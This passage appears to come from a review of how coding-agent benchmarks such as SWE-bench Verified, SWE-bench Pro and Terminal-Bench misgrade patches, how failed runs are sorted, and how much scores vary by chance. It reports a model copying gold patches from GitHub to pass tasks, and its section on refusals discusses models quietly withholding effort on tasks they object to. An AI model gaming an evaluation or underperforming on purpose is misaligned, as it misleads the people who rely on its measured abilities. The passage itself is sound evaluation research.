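The two checks also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers assessed whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution. METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge a particular patch, which depends on style as well as correctness. They accepted only 68% of the gold patches under the same conditions, so they may have turned down some failed patches that did resolve the issue. The sample was also small, with 27 issues, so the 95% confidence interval around 3.7% runs from about 1% to 18%. METR's check is good evidence against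 the idea that most failed patches are correct, but it provides little evidence about the hardest tasks.

### OpenAI's audit of Pro

OpenAI first checked SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks with an automated filter that examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run its tests and look through the repository, which helped them judge whether nearby code supplied the details missing from the prompt. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the benchmark.

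For the second review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, forming a view from the prompt, tests and gold patch before reading the automated analysis. They counted 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Their results differed most from the agent-assisted review on low-coverage tests, which they chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

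Because both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, neither could find a fault that the filter had missed. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, the company that built Pro, later reviewed all 731 tasks. They repaired or removed 480, but this does not mean that 66% of the old grades were wrong. For 228 of those tasks, the main repair was to the grading files or the environment. Another 141 had tests that required something the instructions never stated, 34 had insufficient tests, and 15 had instructions that contradicted the tests. The last three groups make up 26% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's lower figure.

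### Loosening the tests and grading the patches again

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that tests rejected valid fixes in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks similar to SWE-bench's that is used to train agents. For each suspicious check in the tests, an agent wrote a patch that followed the prompt but deliberately differed from the gold patch on that point, and then ran the tests. This shows that the tests can reject correct patches, but not how often they do in practice, because agents may rarely write such patches unprompted.

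Aggarwal and Hu looked for the second kind of evidence in patches that agents had already submitted. They first gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's prompt and tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. A task was flagged only if both models answered no. On held-out tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Most of those tasks were clear cases, so the pair may do worse on borderline ones. The pair flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%).

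Claude Opus 5.5 then loosened the strict requirements in the Verified tests. Each new version of a test had to fail on the unfixed code, pass with the gold patch and still accept patches that had passed before. Aggarwal and Hu regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. These patches had originally failed only fail-to-pass tests, and 1,331 of them (61%) passed the loosened tests.

Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. They also ran it on both the flagged and unflagged tasks without telling Claude why any had been flagged, and allowed it to leave the tests unchanged.

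| Tasks | Claude's instructions | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Loosen the requirements the flaggers named, or decline | 61% |
| Flagged | Loosen only if the tests need it | 49% |
| Not flagged | Loosen one requirement regardless | 29% |
| Not flagged | Loosen only if the tests need it | 0% |

Most of the passes behind the 29% came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% probably includes some incomplete patches on flagged tasks too. For pylint-4661, all 30 submissions passed the loosened test, but a patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nobody asked for, would also pass. The 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model that declined to change the tests behind that figure was one of the two that had judged them fair.

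The 1,331 patches make up about 35% of the top 30 submissions' 3,838 failures. That share probably overstates the effect of strict tests on the flagged tasks, since some of the patches are wrong, but it also leaves out tasks that only one of the two models flagged. Strict tests may well be the largest single fault in Verified, though these results don't show that they cause most failures.

### Wrong patches that pass

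The screening for Verified checked for tests that reject valid patches. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that it did not measure the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong patches. Later studies suggest that this error is common.

In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan, Xue and colleagues compared the gold patches with passing patches that GPT-4 produced in SWE-agent, an early harness. Of the 112 that passed on Verified, they judged 14 incorrect and 11 incomplete, or 22% together. But comparing patches by eye can lead to mistakes. One fix they called incorrect, from the original SWE-bench, reverses a dictionary's keys where the gold patch reverses the dictionary itself. Reversing a Python dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches probably do the same thing.

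Newer studies run code instead. SWE-ABS generated extra tests for Verified, which rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). When the developers inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 whose new tests also depended on particular behaviour of the gold patch, and they revised or removed those tests.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) overturned 26.8% of passing patches by searching for inputs on which a patch behaves differently from the gold patch. This standard is stricter than correctness. For example, a patch for django-16667 that returned the submitted date would fix the crash but behave differently from the gold patch.

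These percentages are shares of passing patches, so they differ from false positive rates, which are shares of all wrong patches. Suppose 75 of 100 patches pass, 15 of those 75 are wrong, and the 25 that fail are also wrong. Then 20% of the passing patches are wrong, but 15 of the 40 wrong patches pass, which is a false positive rate of 37.5%.

On Verified, rejecting correct patches lowers scores and accepting wrong ones raises them by a similar amount. Counting every newly accepted patch in Aggarwal and Hu's experiment would raise a submission's score by 7 to 12 points. Removing a fifth of the passes would lower a score of 75% by 15 points. Both estimates are rough, so it isn't clear whether published scores are too low or too high overall.

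### Datacurve's error rates for Pro

Datacurve, the company behind a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, estimated both error rates for Pro. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong implementations 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. For DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

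Datacurve had an interest in this result. *TestJack* (2026) also found underspecified prompts in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. The official tests may not check the missing details, in which case the omissions would not lead them to reject correct patches.

VentureBeat's wording makes 24% a share of the correct patches and 8.5% a share of the wrong ones. On that reading, the expected pass rate is:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

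For a model that truly solves 80% of the tasks, the pass rate is 0.80 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 0.085 = 0.625. The first term is the share of tasks with correct patches that pass, and the second is the share with wrong patches that pass.

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 76.0% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 49.0% |
| 0% | 8.5% |

A true gap of 20 points shrinks to 13.5, because each point of real improvement adds only 0.675 points (1 − 0.24 − 0.085) to the score. The order of the models stays the same as long as the error rates are the same for all of them.

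The technology site Noqta, which also describes the audit, writes that Pro's tests misgraded roughly a third of the trials. This suggests that 24% and 8.5% are both shares of all trials, since they add up to 32.5%. If they were shares of the correct and the wrong patches, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. But Noqta may have wrongly added two rates with different denominators.

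Suppose that half of all trials passed and that the figures are shares of all trials, so 8.5% were incorrect patches that passed and 24% were correct patches that failed. Then 65.5% of the patches were correct (50 − 8.5 + 24). The tests would have rejected 37% of the correct patches (24 out of 65.5) and accepted 25% of the incorrect ones (8.5 out of 34.5). If two models both had these error rates and their true shares of correct patches differed by 20 points, their pass rates would differ by less than 8 points.

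### Why models score above the 76% cap

If VentureBeat's reading is right and the formula holds for every model, no model can score above 76% on Pro except by luck. Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which implies a true rate of 106%, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

The weakest assumption is that the error rates are the same for every model. A strict test rejects a correct patch only if the patch makes a different choice from the gold patch. A model that reads the surrounding code closely may infer the project's conventions and choose the same names and messages. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks, all labelled fair by people, whose tests require a particular choice that the issue leaves open, such as an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions make that choice.

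A model may also have seen the details in training. In django-14725, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not clearly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Agents with internet access can look up the fix. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied gold patches from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when they blocked the site.

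Scores on Verified also show that faulty tests do not stop every model. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's test, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI called extremely difficult or impossible because of their faults. The total doesn't show whether Opus 5 inferred the missing details or remembered them.

Lenient tests cannot push a score above the cap if the error rates are the same for every task. A wrong patch then has an 8.5% chance of passing and a correct one a 76% chance, so writing wrong patches instead of correct ones only lowers the expected score. Lenient tests could do so if the rates differ between tasks. For instance, if a prompt is misleading, the tests might reject the patch that follows it and accept one that Datacurve's judge would mark as wrong.

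The 24% is also uncertain because it comes from only 30 tasks, and patches for the same task tend to get the same result. If each task's tests either always or never rejected correct patches, the margin of error would be about 15 points, putting the cap between 61% and 91%. The judge may also have made mistakes, and every wrong patch it approved would have inflated the false negative rate.

The formula is therefore useful for showing how misgrading compresses a set of scores, but not for correcting the score of a particular model, especially a strong one.

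### What repairs do to scores and rankings

Repairing the tests and grading the same patches again avoids these assumptions. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) gives two examples. In one task, an overly strict check rejected three patches that implemented the requested behaviour, and all three passed after the repair. In another, the old tests covered only five types of error, so they accepted a patch that should have failed. The repaired tests covered more types and rejected it.

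Larger repairs can move scores by many points. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 Terminal-Bench tasks, 57% of which had tests that didn't match the instructions. The tests for `query-optimize`, for example, required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, which the instructions did not mention. When they ran 19 agents on the old and the repaired version, individual scores shifted by up to 12 points. Pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% on five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower, probably because some repairs made tests stricter and these agents couldn't solve the hard tasks that other repairs had fixed.

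The ranking hardly changed. The correlation between the two orders was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. No agent moved more than three places, though Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code climbed three.

Verified's leaderboard would be less stable. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted, 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank, some by as much as ten places. JoyCode would fall from 14th to 24th, while GPT-5.2 in mini-SWE-agent would rise from 23rd to 14th. The correlation between the old and new orders, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.87. The 30 submissions are within 43 tasks of one another and would each gain between 33 and 60, which is enough variation to reorder those with similar scores. The Terminal-Bench agents were much further apart. Repairs are therefore unlikely to move a weak agent above a strong one, but they can easily change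 the order of two similar agents.

Dan and colleagues repaired Pro mainly by adding missing requirements to the instructions, and they never loosened a hidden test. They accepted an instruction repair from the flagged set only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, solved the repaired task from its text alone. One such task asks for a scan of the applications on a Mac. The test expected the name `Sample` for an application in the folder `Sample.app`, but the instructions did not say to drop `.app`. No configuration had solved the task before the repair, and all five systems shown in the comparison solved it once the instructions stated the rule.

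On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% and the weakest system tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. The rise from the old scores combines the effects of several changes, since Dan and colleagues also removed 89 tasks, fixed the grader and tested newer models. But the strongest systems now fail so few tasks that a lasting inability to write the code can't explain most of their earlier failures on Pro.

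## How many failed runs are the model's own

Several research teams have sorted failed runs by what went wrong. None found that harness errors, environment failures or unexplained exceptions caused most failures. But the teams had removed many such faults before counting, and they assigned most of their labels on the assumption that the hidden tests are right.

### Who sorted the failures, and how

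The four main studies used different methods. *SWE-Next* collected 8,454 runs from models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. About 2,300 failed, and software labelled each failure using signals in the logs.

*Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three harnesses. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and PolyBench Verified, a benchmark of 382 tasks in four programming languages. The paper's software compared the files and functions each agent opened and edited with those the gold patch changes.

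Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to find the earliest stage at which each failed run went wrong. They gave it the issue, the files changed by the gold patch, the agent's patch and the last part of the trajectory. Three people checked 50 of these diagnoses, and each agreed with at least 87.5% of the ones they checked.

In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 150 SWE-bench Verified issues that at least one of three agents, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to solve. Four human annotators examined the runs, with two on each case. They recorded 342 failures, because a run can go wrong in more than one way.

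| Study | Failures sorted | Labels assigned by | Blamed on the environment or harness | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Next* | About 2,300 | Rules applied to logs | 2.4% | Patch fails a required test: 75.7% |
| Kim and colleagues, five stronger models in two harnesses on Verified | 2,104 | Comparison with the gold patch | No such category | Right functions edited, wrong patch: 61–69%, depending on the pairing |
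| Fan and colleagues, four models with their standard harness settings | 982 | GPT-5.5 | No such category | Right lines found, wrong patch: about 46% |
| Liu and colleagues | 342 | Four people | About 10% | Flawed reasoning: about 65% |

SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether written guides help agents, had runtime errors in 0.8% of its trials. This is a share of all trials, not just failed ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the table. If half the trials had failed and every error had caused a failure, errors would account for 1.6% of failures.

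The 2.4% and the 10% also measure different things. The 2.4% covers runs that ended with an unresolved environment or test-runner problem. The 10%, which Liu and colleagues call "environmental friction", covers runs in which the agent could not use its environment properly, for example because it ran a project's tests with the wrong command. Most of the failures in that 10% are therefore the agent's own. The remaining 25% of failures in this study came from missing knowledge.

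### Faults removed before the count

The environment's share is so low partly because the tasks were screened first. To choose its tasks, *SWE-Next* ran the tests before and after 102,582 changes to real projects. The set-up failed for 2.5% of these changes and the test run failed for another 20.8%, so almost a quarter of the candidates had the kind of fault that the claim is about. *SWE-Next* discarded all of them, along with changes that fixed no test or broke one, and kept 2,308 tasks. The 2.4% covers only tasks that passed this screening, and the share would probably be much higher in an unscreened set.

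Kim and colleagues later excluded some runs. Their pass rates imply that the five stronger models failed 1,074 tasks on Verified in SWE-agent, one of the three harnesses, but the team sorted only 992 of these failures. The other 82 runs ended before the agent had produced output or edits that the software could read, as can happen after a crash. Even if set-up faults ended all 82, they would explain only 8% of the stronger models' failures. For the two weakest models, the missing runs make up 28% of failures, so the share caused by set-up faults is much less certain.

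These two models were also left out of the tests with a third harness, LiveSWEAgent, because the service that supplied them kept returning timeouts and rate-limit errors. Each model would have added 882 runs. Counting those runs as failures would have produced a very different mix of causes.

The rules used for *SWE-Next* may also have misclassified some faults. The software labelled 8.7% of failures as cases where the agent found only part of the relevant code, because required tests were missing from the final results. But a test can also be missing because the test tool failed to load it. Another 13.2% of failures had no valid patch, which can be the fault of the model or of the harness. If every failure in both groups were a set-up fault, the share of set-up faults would rise from 2.4% to 24.3%, still far below half.

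This limit applies only to one well-prepared set-up. Harness quality can change the result greatly, as in the three pairings of model and harness where invalid runs made up most of the failures.

### Finding the code and fixing it

To solve an issue, an agent has to find the right file, find the right place in it, write a correct change and check it. Kim and colleagues measured how far each agent got by calculating recall at each stage. For edits, the formula is:

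edit recall = functions changed by both the agent and the gold patch / functions changed by the gold patch

If the gold patch changes two functions and the agent edits one of them, its edit recall is 0.5. That was enough to count as editing the right code, provided the agent had also reached the threshold for opening the right files and reading the right functions. The threshold is generous, since an agent can miss half the functions that need changing. When the researchers raised it to 0.7, the share of failures with the right functions but a wrong patch fell to between 53% and 59% for the stronger models in SWE-agent, but this was still the largest group.

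The result depends more on the benchmark. With the same models and the same two harnesses, only 21–34% of failures on PolyBench fell into this group, and the agents more often failed to reach the right files or functions. The finding that agents can fail after finding the code therefore applies widely, but the 60–69% figure is specific to Verified.

Fan and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models fail later in the process. The table shows what percentage of each model's failures first went wrong at each stage.

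| Model | Failed runs | Finding the file | Finding the lines | Writing the patch | Checking the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 374 | 56.3 | 9.1 | 32.4 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 280 | 44.3 | 8.9 | 44.6 | 2.1 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 171 | 16.4 | 11.7 | 64.9 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 157 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 60.3 | 7.1 |

Patch failures make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures because it makes fewer mistakes at the earlier stages, not because it writes worse patches. The largest Nemotron model had about 111 patch failures and the smallest about 121, even though the largest reached the patching stage far more often.

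In one of the human annotators' cases, sympy-12420, SymPy crashes in `radsimp.py` because a function there receives an empty list. The agent changed that function to handle the crash, but the mistake was in `sqrtdenest.py`, which should have checked the values before passing them on. Liu and colleagues count such a run as flawed reasoning because the agent treated the place where the error appeared as its cause.

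In django-11239, the agent had to pass security settings from Django to `psql`, a command-line program for PostgreSQL databases, but did not know how to do so. It put them in a kind of command-line argument that `psql` does not use for this purpose, instead of setting environment variables such as `PGSSLMODE`.

Agents also lose correct work. Kim and colleagues examined 914 SWE-agent failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 39.7% of them, the agent had either edited the right file at least three times without keeping any of those edits, or written something close to the gold patch and later overwritten or damaged it. They call this pattern "coherence collapse". A second annotator labelled 100 of the failures, with good agreement on the broad categories (kappa 0.80).

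In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the same patch as the human developers and then destroyed it. All five earlier versions passed when the researchers submitted them to the grader, so neither a broken grading environment nor an overly strict test can explain these failures. A harness that saved the earlier versions could have rescued the runs, but only if it could recognise the correct version without seeing the developers' patch.

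A model can be responsible for a failed run and still be capable of solving the issue. Liu and colleagues took 108 issues that the OpenHands agent had failed and added a second agent to review its plans and point out mistakes. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model as in the failed runs, and together they solved 24 of the issues. The researchers did not rerun the original agent alone for comparison, so some of these issues might have passed on a second attempt without a reviewer. But the 24 passes show that the hidden tests for those issues could be satisfied.

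### Labels that record where a run went wrong

A category such as "failed to find the file" describes the stage at which a run failed, but it is easy to mistake for the cause. When Fan and colleagues replaced Mistral's full set of tools with a bare command line, keeping the model and tasks the same, its failures at this stage rose from about 25 to about 113. The change of tools caused the increase, but the judge had no category for a poor match between a model and its tools, so the labels make Mistral look much worse at finding code.

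The labels also don't show when the harness cut a run short because it ran out of context. Without context management, overflows caused about a sixth of failures even with a 128,000-token window. Yet the share of failures at each stage differed by less than six percentage points from the share in runs where the harness prevented every overflow.

The *SWE-Next* runs were limited to 40 steps, and most failed runs reached that limit. Some of the 75.7% labelled as patch-quality failures may therefore be unfinished work that the agent could have corrected with more steps. *SWE-Next* also reports that 78.4% of failed runs reached the "finish" step, so at least 65.8% must have both finished and hit the limit. This overlap makes it hard to tell how many runs the limit cut short.

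Labels that name a cause can also be wrong. *SWE-Next* includes an example of an environment fault from Pex, a tool for packaging Python programs. After the agent's edit, a test still failed because Python could not find the module `contextvars`. This module joined the standard library in Python 3.7, so the container may have had an older version. But the issue was about broken imports from the standard library, and the failing test checks that this library is available. The error could equally come from the bug that the agent failed to fix.

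Faulty tests are a bigger problem for these studies. If a test rejects a correct patch made in the right place, Kim and colleagues' method counts the run as a wrong patch. *SWE-Next* classifies such runs the same way and attributes the failures to missing a detail "required to match the gold behavior". Some of those details may not have been in the task description. Liu and colleagues had no category for faulty tests either.

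Correct patches that the tests rejected could make up a large share of the failures. Aggarwal and Hu found that about 35% of the top submissions' failures on Verified passed after Claude loosened the tests, although some of those patches were wrong. In SWE-agent, patches to the right functions make up about two thirds of the stronger models' sorted failures. If tests wrongly rejected 35% of all these failures, and every wrongly rejected patch was to the right functions, just over half of that group would be correct. This estimate is probably too high, because the top submissions came from stronger agents, which write more correct patches for a test to reject. METR's much smaller sample suggests a far lower rate of wrongful rejection.

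The evidence against the claim about harness and environment faults is therefore much stronger than the evidence that nearly all failures come from the model. On a well-run benchmark, faulty tests may well cause more failures than crashes do.

Comparing patches with the gold patch also penalises unusual solutions. In 106 (8.6%) of the successful runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the agent edited fewer than 80% of the functions in the gold patch. Some of these runs fixed the bug in a different part of the code. If a test had wrongly rejected one of these patches, the software could have attributed the failure to the agent looking in the wrong place.

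### When setting up the environment is part of the task

SWE-bench gives the agent a container with the project already installed. Developers often have to set up the project themselves, by finding the right versions of packages, compiling the code and working out how to run the tests. Some benchmarks include this setup in the task. In ABC-Bench, agents work on the server side of an application and must get the service running before tests can send requests to it. In SaaSBench, which covers online business software, 63.5% of units never ran stably.

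Failures of this kind are common when agents start from an unprepared repository. *RepoLaunch*, a Microsoft paper, reports that agents on the GitTaskBench benchmark failed to build a working environment in 65% of cases, before they had started on the issue. The paper introduces agents built to set up these environments. One agent installs the packages and compiles the code, and another checks that most tests pass, including those for the core functions. If the check fails, the first agent tries again.

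The system has an overall build success rate of 78%. The team reports an average of around 80% across nine programming languages on Linux and Windows, ranging from 72.3% for Go to 92.0% for C#. On Windows, where set-up is more complicated, the team allowed the first agent 90 steps instead of 60. People checked 100 of the builds the second agent had approved and found only two incomplete.

The failed builds are harder to interpret. An old project may depend on a package that is no longer available, so even a skilled developer might fail. Without a known working build, an evaluator can't tell a hard set-up from an impossible one. For a separate comparison with other tools, the team used 152 tasks from existing benchmarks, whose developers had already built working environments for them.

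Whether a set-up failure counts against the agent depends on what the task asks for and whether anyone could have succeeded under the same conditions.

| Situation | Does it count against the agent? |
|---|---|
| The benchmark promises a working container but supplies a broken one | No |
| The container works, but the agent can't work out how to run the project's tests | Yes |
| The agent breaks a working installation | Yes |
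| The task includes set-up, and a known method works with the same machine, network and limits | Yes |
| The task includes set-up, but a download site is down | No, and the evaluator should repeat the run |
| The task includes set-up, but nobody has shown that it can be done | Unclear |

The second case covers much of the environmental friction that Liu and colleagues describe. In projects such as Django and Sphinx, agents often spent many turns trying to reproduce the bug before they could start fixing it. A new developer on either project would also have to learn how its tests work, so this difficulty is part of the job.

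*RepoLaunch* points out that even when set-up is a fair part of the test, a single pass rate doesn't show which skill an agent lacks. Suppose one agent prepares 50% of the environments and solves 80% of the issues in them, while another prepares 80% and solves 50%. Both score 40%. The first would do much better on SWE-bench, where the environment is ready, and the second would be more useful for getting neglected projects to run. Separate scores for set-up and repair would show this difference.

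### Refusals and withheld effort

A run can also fail because the model declines the task. A refusal usually leaves an empty patch, which the grader counts as a failure even though the container, the harness and the tests all worked. This failure doesn't show that the model couldn't solve the task. Refusals caused some of the remaining errors in Terminal-Bench 4.0 but are probably rarer on SWE-bench, where most issues concern ordinary bugs.

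Withheld effort is harder to detect because the model appears to attempt the task. For example, a model might object to a task's purpose and do worse work on it without saying so.

None of the four sorting studies has a category for withheld effort. An agent that holds back can still edit the right function, finish normally and submit a patch that fails the tests, so its run would look like an ordinary patch-quality failure. The studies therefore can't show whether models ever hold back on SWE-bench, and a wrong patch from a working set-up doesn't prove that the model did its best.

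How a refusal should count depends on what the score is for. A refusal leaves the bug unfixed, so someone choosing a tool for daily work can reasonably count it as a failure, but someone estimating what the model can do should report refusals separately.

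## How much scores vary by chance between runs

Knowing why a run failed does not show whether the same agent would fail the same task again. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two Django tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. An evaluator who ran each task only once would have had a 9% chance of seeing both fail, and those results would not show that the agent can nearly always solve django-10914.

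Agents often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. In ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, the model Laguna-XS.2 passed at least once and failed at least once on 40.6% of the tasks, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so on 34.8%. These shares depend on the number of attempts. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task, ten attempts will include at least one failure about 65% of the time.

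### Why identical runs diverge

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make runs repeatable.

A model's output can vary between runs even when it always picks the most probable token. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on how the server splits up the work and which other requests it handles at the same time. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the runs then diverge.

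*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs of Qwen3-32B on django-9296, a task where the agent has to let programmers loop directly over Django's `Paginator` class. Both runs used temperature 0 and began with the same 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

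Differences between machines and tests that fail at random add to this variation.

### How far the whole score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings. They ran each of these 12 set-ups ten times on all 500 Verified tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in one harness at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature to 0 did not make scores steadier for any model in either harness, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

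The gap between the highest and lowest scores in ten runs is larger than the typical gap between two runs. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent would typically differ by about 1.7 points. If each system is run only once, an improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance.

The models in this experiment solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks. Scores close to 100% have less room to vary. At 97.0%, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed about 0.8 percentage points if chance affects each task independently. That limit is still as large as the gap between the first and third models on the Vals AI leaderboard.

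The total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when the results of many individual tasks change. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite that all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, although the set of solved tasks changed considerably. In *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web development, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the experimenters repeated a run at temperature 0. An analysis of the failures from a single run will therefore include some that happened by chance.

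### The standard error of a pass rate

The usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error, which estimates how far a score would typically land from its long-run average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that an agent either passes or fails:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p) / n). For 80% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it is about 80% ± 3.5 points.

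The formula treats the 500 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. The interval accounts for chance in how hard the sampled tasks are and in how well the agent happens to do on them. It does not account for faulty tests, broken containers or remembered answers.

The interval may also be too narrow for Verified, because the tasks are not independent. Almost half come from Django, and an agent that knows Django well will probably do well on many of them. Miller recommends correcting the standard error for such clusters. On one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

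Averaging repeated runs reduces only the chance variation between attempts at the same tasks. Devstral-2, the strongest model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5% in one harness. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run, while the standard deviation of the scores between runs was 1.1 points. Averaging ten runs would narrow the 95% interval only from about ±4.2 to ±3.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

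Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, found the same imbalance on a benchmark of 100 new programming tasks with partial credit. With five runs per task, the choice of tasks accounted for an uncertainty of ±3.3 to ±5.5 points, depending on the model, and variation between runs accounted for only ±0.4 to ±1.9 points. Leaderboards that report only the uncertainty from variation between runs make their scores look more precise than they are, unless readers care only about those exact tasks.

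Counting every attempt as a new task causes a similar error. A reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that this would make the intervals half as wide as they should be.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose two models both score around 80% on Verified. Both were tested on the same 500 tasks, so neither had an easier set. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing their results task by task. If each model had been tested on a different set of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, and a lead would have to reach 5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

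Only the tasks on which the models disagree affect the result. If model A alone solves b tasks and model B alone solves c, the lead is b − c tasks. Two equally good models should split these tasks roughly evenly, like coin tosses. The lead is significant if it is larger than about

1.96 × √(b + c)

With 61 disagreements, A needs a lead of about 16 tasks, or 3.2 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, on Verified and many other benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. For a score of 80%, that makes the threshold about 3.5 points.

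A paired comparison, which compares two models task by task, can detect a difference even when the models' separate intervals overlap. On the ExpertCrowd tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% ± 4.3. Those intervals overlap, but the paired interval for Fable's lead is 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero. Claude Opus 5.5's 3.6-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could be due to chance, because its paired interval, −1.4 to 9.7 points, includes zero.

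Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, applied a paired test to the top 30 submissions on the official Verified leaderboard, all from 2025 or earlier. None of the 29 pairs of submissions adjacent in rank differed significantly. Their scores differed by a median of one task, although a median of 61 tasks were solved by only one submission in the pair. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 tasks could distinguish between them.

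Removing the shared tasks would spread the scores out but would not help to separate the systems, because a paired test already excludes them. The test can detect differences that are large enough: on the original benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. A lack of significance doesn't prove that two systems are equally good, because each submission had only one run and the test can't detect a small difference.

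Repeated runs help more with comparing models than with measuring a single model's score. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so comparing their scores cancels out most of the effect of task choice but leaves the random variation between runs. Wang used Verified to compare two versions of a model as they trained from the same starting point. Task choice contributed only about a sixth as much uncertainty as random variation between attempts. Averaging the results of five successive versions increased a lead of 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance, to 3.5.

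Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36. With that many runs, there is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size on the same 500 tasks.

### Hard issue, weak model or bad run

An agent can fail because the issue is hard, because the model is weak or because this particular attempt went badly. The Rasch model, which researchers also use to analyse school exams, expresses this in one formula:

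probability of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here a is the language model's ability and d is the issue's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The chance of a pass is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when ability is two units higher than difficulty, and 12% when ability is two units lower. Even a strong model therefore sometimes fails an easy issue.

A single failure isn't enough to tell whether the issue was hard, the model was weak or the attempt was unlucky. Other models' results on the same issue help to estimate the issue's difficulty, and the same model's results on other issues help to estimate the model's ability. Only repeated attempts show how much the model's success on that issue depends on chance.

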